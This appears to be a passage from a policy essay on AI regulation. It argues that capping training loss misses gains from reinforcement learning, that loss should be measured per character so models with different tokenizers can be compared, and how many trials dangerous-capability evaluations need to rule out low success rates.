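Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December but listed this as a caveat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Someone tracking only loss would have missed the difference. A limit on loss could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, so regulators would need to track both loss and capability scores.

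Comparing different companies' models also requires a common unit. Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, and each piece is easier to predict, so their loss per piece looks lower. Measuring loss per character on the same hidden text would remove this difference.

For dangerous abilities, evaluators should measure success rates far below the level that would make a system useful to an ordinary firm. A system that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a simulated bank break-in still has a 12% chance of failing 20 in a row. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 varied attempts with no successes. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so evaluators should build such tests while the models still fail them.
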